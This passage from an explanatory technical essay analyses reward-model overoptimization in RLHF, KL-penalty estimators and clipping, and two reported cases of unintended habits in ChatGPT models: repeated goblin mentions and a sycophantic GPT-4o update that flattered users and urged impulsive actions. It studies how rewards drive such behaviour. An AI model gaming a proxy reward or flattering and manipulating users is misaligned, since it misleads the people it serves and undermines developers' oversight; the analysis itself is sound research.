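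These formulas are empirical fits. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, which extends the KL range from about 6 nats to 10. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near zero KL, where its slope becomes infinite. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic formula.

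Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the coefficient, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the initial policy, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training earlier. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without a measurable gain in gold reward. The tilt formula can account for both results, because the tilted distribution has the highest proxy reward for its divergence. A penalty that brings the policy closer to that distribution should therefore raise the proxy reward, but the increase can come from error in the proxy. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO also limits each update, which slows movement away from the initial policy even when the coefficient is zero.

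The same experiments suggest that the trained policies were far from the tilt. PPO had a much larger KL divergence from the reference than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimization. Best-of-N's divergence is at least that of the tilt with the same mean proxy reward, so by the Pythagorean relation described earlier, PPO's policy diverged from the tilt by at least as much as PPO's divergence exceeded best-of-N's.

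### What causes the fall

Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward to dependence between error and value, though they don't rule out heavy-tailed error. If dependence is the cause, they suggest building reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people prefer.

The best-of-N results help separate these explanations. Best-of-N involves no training, so incomplete optimization can't have caused the fall. If error is independent of value for each prompt, best-of-N can't push the mean value below its starting level, however heavy the error's tail is, for the same reason that threshold selection can't. Heavy-tailed error could at most cancel the gain. But the fitted best-of-N curve falls below the starting level once d exceeds a/b. If gold reward follows the curve that far, error must depend on value. A decline that stops above the starting level is consistent with either explanation.

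Gao and colleagues also reject independent normal noise as a full explanation, since gold reward would then always rise with proxy reward. They think the main cause is that the reward model fails on responses unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model might keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. The error would then not be independent, because it would be largest on answers that are too long.

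Later theory also connects the problem to the change in distribution. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the error in a policy's mean reward is at most

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\times\;\text{root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data}$$

where χ² measures how far the policy's responses are from that data. If rewards are roughly normal and the data come from the reference, the square root equals exp(KL) for a tilt. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could then grow to 1, the whole scale, at about 3 nats. The bound limits the possible damage but doesn't establish that real errors grow this quickly, or that they cause the fall.

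### Limited parameters, early stopping and unseen responses

A network can't adjust each response to each prompt separately, and this matters more when the cases are similar. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes a simple model that represents an old behavior and a new one as normal distributions. When the two barely overlap, training toward a target that includes both hardly disturbs the old one. With the copied suggestions, by contrast, questions with right and wrong suggestions look almost the same, so what the network learned from one kind carried over to the other.

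Stopping early also doesn't generally produce a weaker tilt. Suppose the policy in the three-response example has one adjustable score per response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and we follow the exact gradient of the objective at β = 1. Each score changes at a rate proportional to the response's current probability. At the start, B's score rises faster than C's because B is five times as common, even though C's reward is three times as high.

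| Mean reward 0.81 | A (r = 0) | B (r = 1) | C (r = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient training, stopped early | 47% | 40% | 14% |
| Tilt at β = 2 | 52% | 31% | 17% |

If training continued to convergence, the policy would reach the tilt at β = 1, with probabilities of 29%, 29% and 42%. The probability of B therefore rises well above its final value before falling. Stopping at the first row would give the same mean reward as the tilt but a different mixture of responses.

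This calculation uses the exact gradient, which includes every response. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, so it can't reinforce a response that is never sampled. With eight samples per prompt, a response with a probability of one in a thousand appears in 0.8% of groups. If its reward exceeds the others' rewards by 10β, the tilt gives it 96% of the probability, yet most training runs would never sample it on that prompt. A GRPO group whose responses all receive the same reward adds nothing to the reward part of the update.

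Missing samples can also make a policy lose a behavior it already has. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that a small batch may contain no examples of the old behavior, so the update optimizes only for the new one. To prevent this, they mix stored examples of the old behavior into each batch and weight them so that the average gradient stays the same. Their proof is for a mathematical model in which the two behaviors are known in advance.

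### When the code applies a different penalty

If the gradient is that of a different penalty, training won't reach the tilted distribution, however long it runs. Many programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses, add the estimate to the training loss, and differentiate it with the samples held fixed. This ignores how changing the policy changes which responses it samples, so the gradient can be wrong on average even when the estimate is correct on average.

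Direct calculation gives the following results, with w = π(y)/π_ref(y) and responses drawn from the current policy:

| Estimate in the loss | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| log w | KL(π, π_ref) | zero |
| (log w)²/2 | close to KL(π, π_ref) when w is near 1 | gradient of KL(π, π_ref) |
| 1/w − 1 + log w | KL(π, π_ref) | gradient of KL(π_ref, π) |

Let w be a sampled response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. If log w is added to the loss as an estimate of the KL divergence and differentiated directly, it gives no penalty on average because its expected gradient is zero. Subtracting β log w from each response's reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, avoids this problem. The estimate (log w)²/2 has the right expected gradient when differentiated directly, even though its average value only approximates the KL divergence.

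The last estimate penalizes KL divergence in the opposite direction, which changes the best policy. That policy's weights are proportional to 1/(μ − r), where the constant μ is above the highest reward and is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1 in the three-response example, A, B and C get 23%, 12% and 65%, compared with 29%, 29% and 42% under the tilt. Soubki and colleagues used this estimate token by token in their internal-feature experiment, although their coefficient was small and training was short.

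Tang and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues (2025), who found that several common KL estimators give biased gradients and that the choice of estimator can affect training stability. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who describe another source of bias. Some implementations use samples from an older version of the policy without reweighting them to represent the current one.

Clipping changes the penalty more directly, by limiting each log ratio to the range from −τ to τ. Developers sometimes do this because a few responses with extreme log ratios can make the estimated divergence very noisy. Tang and colleagues show that a smaller τ reduces sampling error, but clipping also leaves a mismatch with the intended objective that more data can't remove. Their bound on the sampling error is proportional to 1 + 2βτ.

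The mismatch can be large because the clipped penalty per sample stops growing once a response is much more common than under the reference. In the three-response example with β = 1 and τ = 2, the tilt multiplies C's probability by 8.4, which is already above the clipping limit of e², or about 7.4. Making C even more common doesn't raise the penalty per sample, so the policy that maximizes the clipped objective gives A, B and C about 9%, 9% and 81%.

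GRPO usually also divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, this increases the gap between them from 1 to about 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the current success rate on the prompt. The gap is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. With β fixed, the effective tilt strength is about five times as large on the harder prompt and changes as the model improves, so no single λ describes the whole run.

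When the reference is reset between rounds, the tilts compose exactly only if each round reaches its optimum, so the result of several unfinished rounds may not be a tilt of the original reference. Zhu and colleagues' method for image generators samples from a separate version of the model, because training can become unstable when the moving reference gets too close to the current model. It also varies the penalty toward the pretrained model according to reward, to speed up early learning and limit later exploitation of the reward. These changes may improve training, but the final policy can no longer be predicted from a single reference and β.

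### Training without a penalty

Omitting the KL penalty is now an established choice for training reasoning models, as in DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Two of the three experiments by Soubki and colleagues also omitted it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* notes that reinforcement learning doesn't always use an explicit penalty toward the starting model. These examples don't show what share of training runs omit the penalty.

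The same paper defends the tilt as a model of such runs. Training starts from the reference policy and usually stops before it converges, so the trained policy usually stays close to the reference in KL divergence. But a policy can be close to the reference without being close to the tilt, and this difference can affect which correct answers the policy still produces.

With β = 0 and a reward that only checks correctness, every policy that is always correct is optimal. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution converges to the one that keeps the reference odds among correct answers. Without a penalty, the objective doesn't distinguish among these policies, so the result of training depends on the updates.

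Suppose the reference gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, one correct answer 30% and another correct answer 10%. If the policy has a separate score for each answer, following the exact gradient without a penalty gives:

| Accuracy | Odds of the two correct answers, gradient training | Odds under the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (reference) | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 8 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 99% | 24 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

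Both correct answers earn the same reward, but the more common one gains probability faster because each answer's score changes in proportion to its current probability. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation changes how fast the probabilities move but not the path they follow. In a real network, shared parameters could reduce or increase the more common answer's advantage.

When training raises one answer's probability faster than another's, a KL penalty counteracts the imbalance by penalizing the faster-growing answer more. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reports a toy experiment with 100 actions and two separate rewarded regions. GRPO kept both regions at every positive β tested. Self-distillation, which trains the model to match what it would produce after seeing a correct example, collapsed to one region at every β tested. The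 optimal policy for self-distillation favors answers that resemble the examples, so a stronger penalty doesn't restore the missing region.

The tilt is still useful as a benchmark when training has no penalty. For a reward that only marks answers right or wrong, the smallest divergence that can raise a prompt's success rate from s to p is

$$p\log\frac{p}{s}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-s}$$

A developer can estimate this minimum from the two success rates, without computing Z, and compare it with the trained policy's measured divergence. Any excess comes from changes in the relative odds among correct answers or among wrong ones. In the example, raising accuracy from 40% to 99% requires at least 0.86 nats. The gradient-trained policy diverges by 1.02 nats, and almost all of the extra 0.16 nats comes from favoring one correct answer over the other.

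## What has been observed in released models

OpenAI has published two accounts of how training gave ChatGPT models unintended habits, one of repeatedly mentioning goblins and the other of flattering users. In both, OpenAI identifies a reward that it thinks favored the habit, so the covariance identity is a possible explanation. Neither account includes the probabilities or reward values needed to calculate how large the change should have been.

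### Goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for specific verbal habits and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had seen a few uses of them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the source only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

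The words were most common in responses to users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent as in ChatGPT's other responses. The prompt alone might explain much of this difference, since a model told to be playful could mention goblins without any special training.

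OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to examine the rewards by comparing reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

In the covariance identity, g is 1 for a response that mentions a goblin or gremlin and 0 otherwise, and r is the Nerdy reward. If responses with these words have a higher mean reward than other responses to the same prompt, g and r have a positive covariance. Comparing outputs within each task was therefore right, since pooling the tasks could have given the wrong sign. The outputs came from training, so the audit indicates whether further training would have made the words more or less frequent.

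The higher scores in the audit may have reflected a playful style that accompanied the goblins, rather than the goblins themselves. Removing the creatures from a response and scoring it again would help to settle this, but OpenAI reports no such test. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was in any of them.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction as forbidding talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely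 and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

### Spread to prompts without the reward

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt. The ideal formula tilts the responses to each prompt separately, so creature words should have stayed as common as before under other prompts unless some other reward favored them. But OpenAI found that as their use rose under the Nerdy prompt during training, it rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The second rise could still have been tiny in absolute terms. For example, mentions might have tripled from 1% to 3% of responses under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% elsewhere.

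A likely reason is that the same parameters produce the responses to every prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated this effect in a network small enough that they could compute the probability of every answer. The network solved 64 multiplication problems, and a faulty checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Both answers earned the same reward, so the tilt would leave the wrong answer's share of accepted answers at its starting level, which averaged about 13%.

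After training, this share was 2.5% when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64, the share averaged 16% over ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%. With triple the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer made almost no difference.

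They explain the result by writing the rate of change of an answer's log-probability as a sum of effects from all the prompts. Prompts where a wrong answer is accepted tend to make that answer more common across all prompts, and prompts where it is rejected tend to make it rarer. If no reward penalized goblins on ordinary prompts, training on those prompts would have done little to offset the Nerdy reward. An update that adds the same amount to a word's log-probability under two prompts multiplies the word's frequency under both by the same factor. That would account for the similar proportions in OpenAI's data, although OpenAI hasn't published a test of this explanation.

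OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some rewarded outputs contained creature words, and using model outputs in later supervised fine-tuning made those words even more common. A search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The tilt formula assumes a fixed reference policy, but this loop builds the habit into the next starting model, so applying the same reward again adds to the earlier tilt. The loop could also carry the habit directly to other prompts if a response written under the Nerdy prompt became a training example without that prompt.

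In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on responses that all mentioned goblins, to study how far the habit spreads. They kept the system prompt fixed during training, then tested the models under that prompt and others. In some runs, they first taught the models the same habit with no system prompt.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
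|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only under a persona prompt produced a habit of mentioning goblins that was almost confined to that prompt. In a model that already had the habit, the same training raised mentions under other prompts by about 22 percentage points. This gives some support to OpenAI's view that reused outputs helped spread the habit.

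One of the prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After training under that prompt alone, mentions were 61.9 percentage points more common under it than under other prompts. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI reported relative increases, and even a rise to 0.4% can be a large relative increase if the habit was almost absent before. The training methods also differed, since the experiment used examples instead of reward to teach the habit.

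A KL penalty can limit the spread of a rewarded behavior if it covers prompts where the reward doesn't apply. Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and, when there was no system prompt, penalized it for departing from its original behavior. The rate of goblin mentions under other prompts was 4.5% with the penalty and 39.4% without it, while the rate under the training prompt was slightly higher with the penalty. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a KL penalty.

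### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognized the problem by April 27, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

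In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It later explained that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift.

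The attribute g here is agreement or flattery, and the reward is a weighted sum of several signals. The covariance of g with the reward is the same weighted sum of its covariances with the signals, so under a weak tilt the weights can determine whether agreement rises or falls. In an invented example where agreement has a covariance of −0.03 with the primary reward and +0.02 with user ratings, a weak tilt raises agreement only if user ratings have more than 1.5 times the weight of the primary reward.

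| Training | Weight on primary reward | Weight on user ratings | Covariance of agreement with total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 0 | −0.030 |
| User ratings added | 1 | 1 | −0.010 |
| Primary reward halved | 0.5 | 0 | −0.015 |
| Both changes | 0.5 | 1 | +0.005 |

Agreement still declines after either change alone but rises after both. A developer who tested each change separately would see no problem, which fits OpenAI's description.

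The evidence that the reward favored the habit is weaker than in the goblin case. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no comparison of user ratings for more and less agreeable responses to the same prompt. There is some reason to expect a positive covariance, because ChatGPT users rate responses to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes sycophancy worse. Memory also affects the model's input, so any contribution it made may not have come through the reward.

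OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. None of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version.

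The measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just made part of the reward. If training raises user ratings, the model should do well in such a trial whether or not its answers have become more useful, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block releases over behavioral problems even when user trial results are good.

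### Limits of the evidence

In both cases, a trait that the developer hadn't meant to reward became more common, and in the goblin case OpenAI also measured a reward that favored it. Neither case shows whether the tilt formula predicts the size of the change correctly, because OpenAI hasn't published the reference probabilities, reward values, β or KL divergence.

Suppose GPT-5.1 were an exact tilt of its predecessor. For a rare word, a 175% rise means the tilt multiplied the word's odds by about 2.75, and the logarithm of 2.75 is about 1. A reward advantage of 1 at β = 1 and an advantage of 0.1 at β = 0.1 would both produce this rise, so the figures don't distinguish between them. GPT-5.1's predecessor also may not have been its reference policy.

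The same calculation suggests why a KL penalty might not prevent such a habit. If one response in 10,000 mentioned a goblin, raising that rate by 175% would require only about 0.0001 nats of divergence. At β = 1, a reward advantage of 1 for responses with goblins would outweigh the resulting penalty, even though the advantage applies to few responses.

How often a word appears in ChatGPT's responses also depends on what users ask for. Even with no change to the model, retiring the Nerdy personality would have cut mentions of "goblin" by about two-thirds if its users had then received responses like everyone else's. OpenAI attributes a drop in mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking to the retirement. The tilt formula predicts changes for a fixed set of prompts, so a test of it would need to hold the prompts constant.

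The fixes don't show what caused the behavior either. OpenAI both removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered the data, and the GPT-4o rollback reversed every change in the update at once. Shapira and colleagues describe the evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy as mostly observational, and note that it often leaves unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or their interaction is responsible. If researchers had the models from before and after each update, they could at least measure how much of a change came from reweighting responses, as Soubki and colleagues did in their experiments.

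Published cases are also unlikely to be typical. *the goblins are the paperclips*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people noticed this habit because it involved a single, searchable noun. Changes in formatting, how often a model uses its tools, or how it frames an ambiguous question would be harder to spot. The post argues that rewards probably affect behavior outside their intended conditions much more often than such episodes suggest. This is plausible, but two cases noticed because they were conspicuous can't establish how common the problem is.

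Neither the goblin references nor the flattery shows whether the reward was heavy-tailed. OpenAI published no reward values, and the behavior doesn't resemble the rare, extreme responses in the theorems about heavy tails. Both appeared in ordinary conversations, and a modest scoring advantage could have produced them even with a bounded reward.
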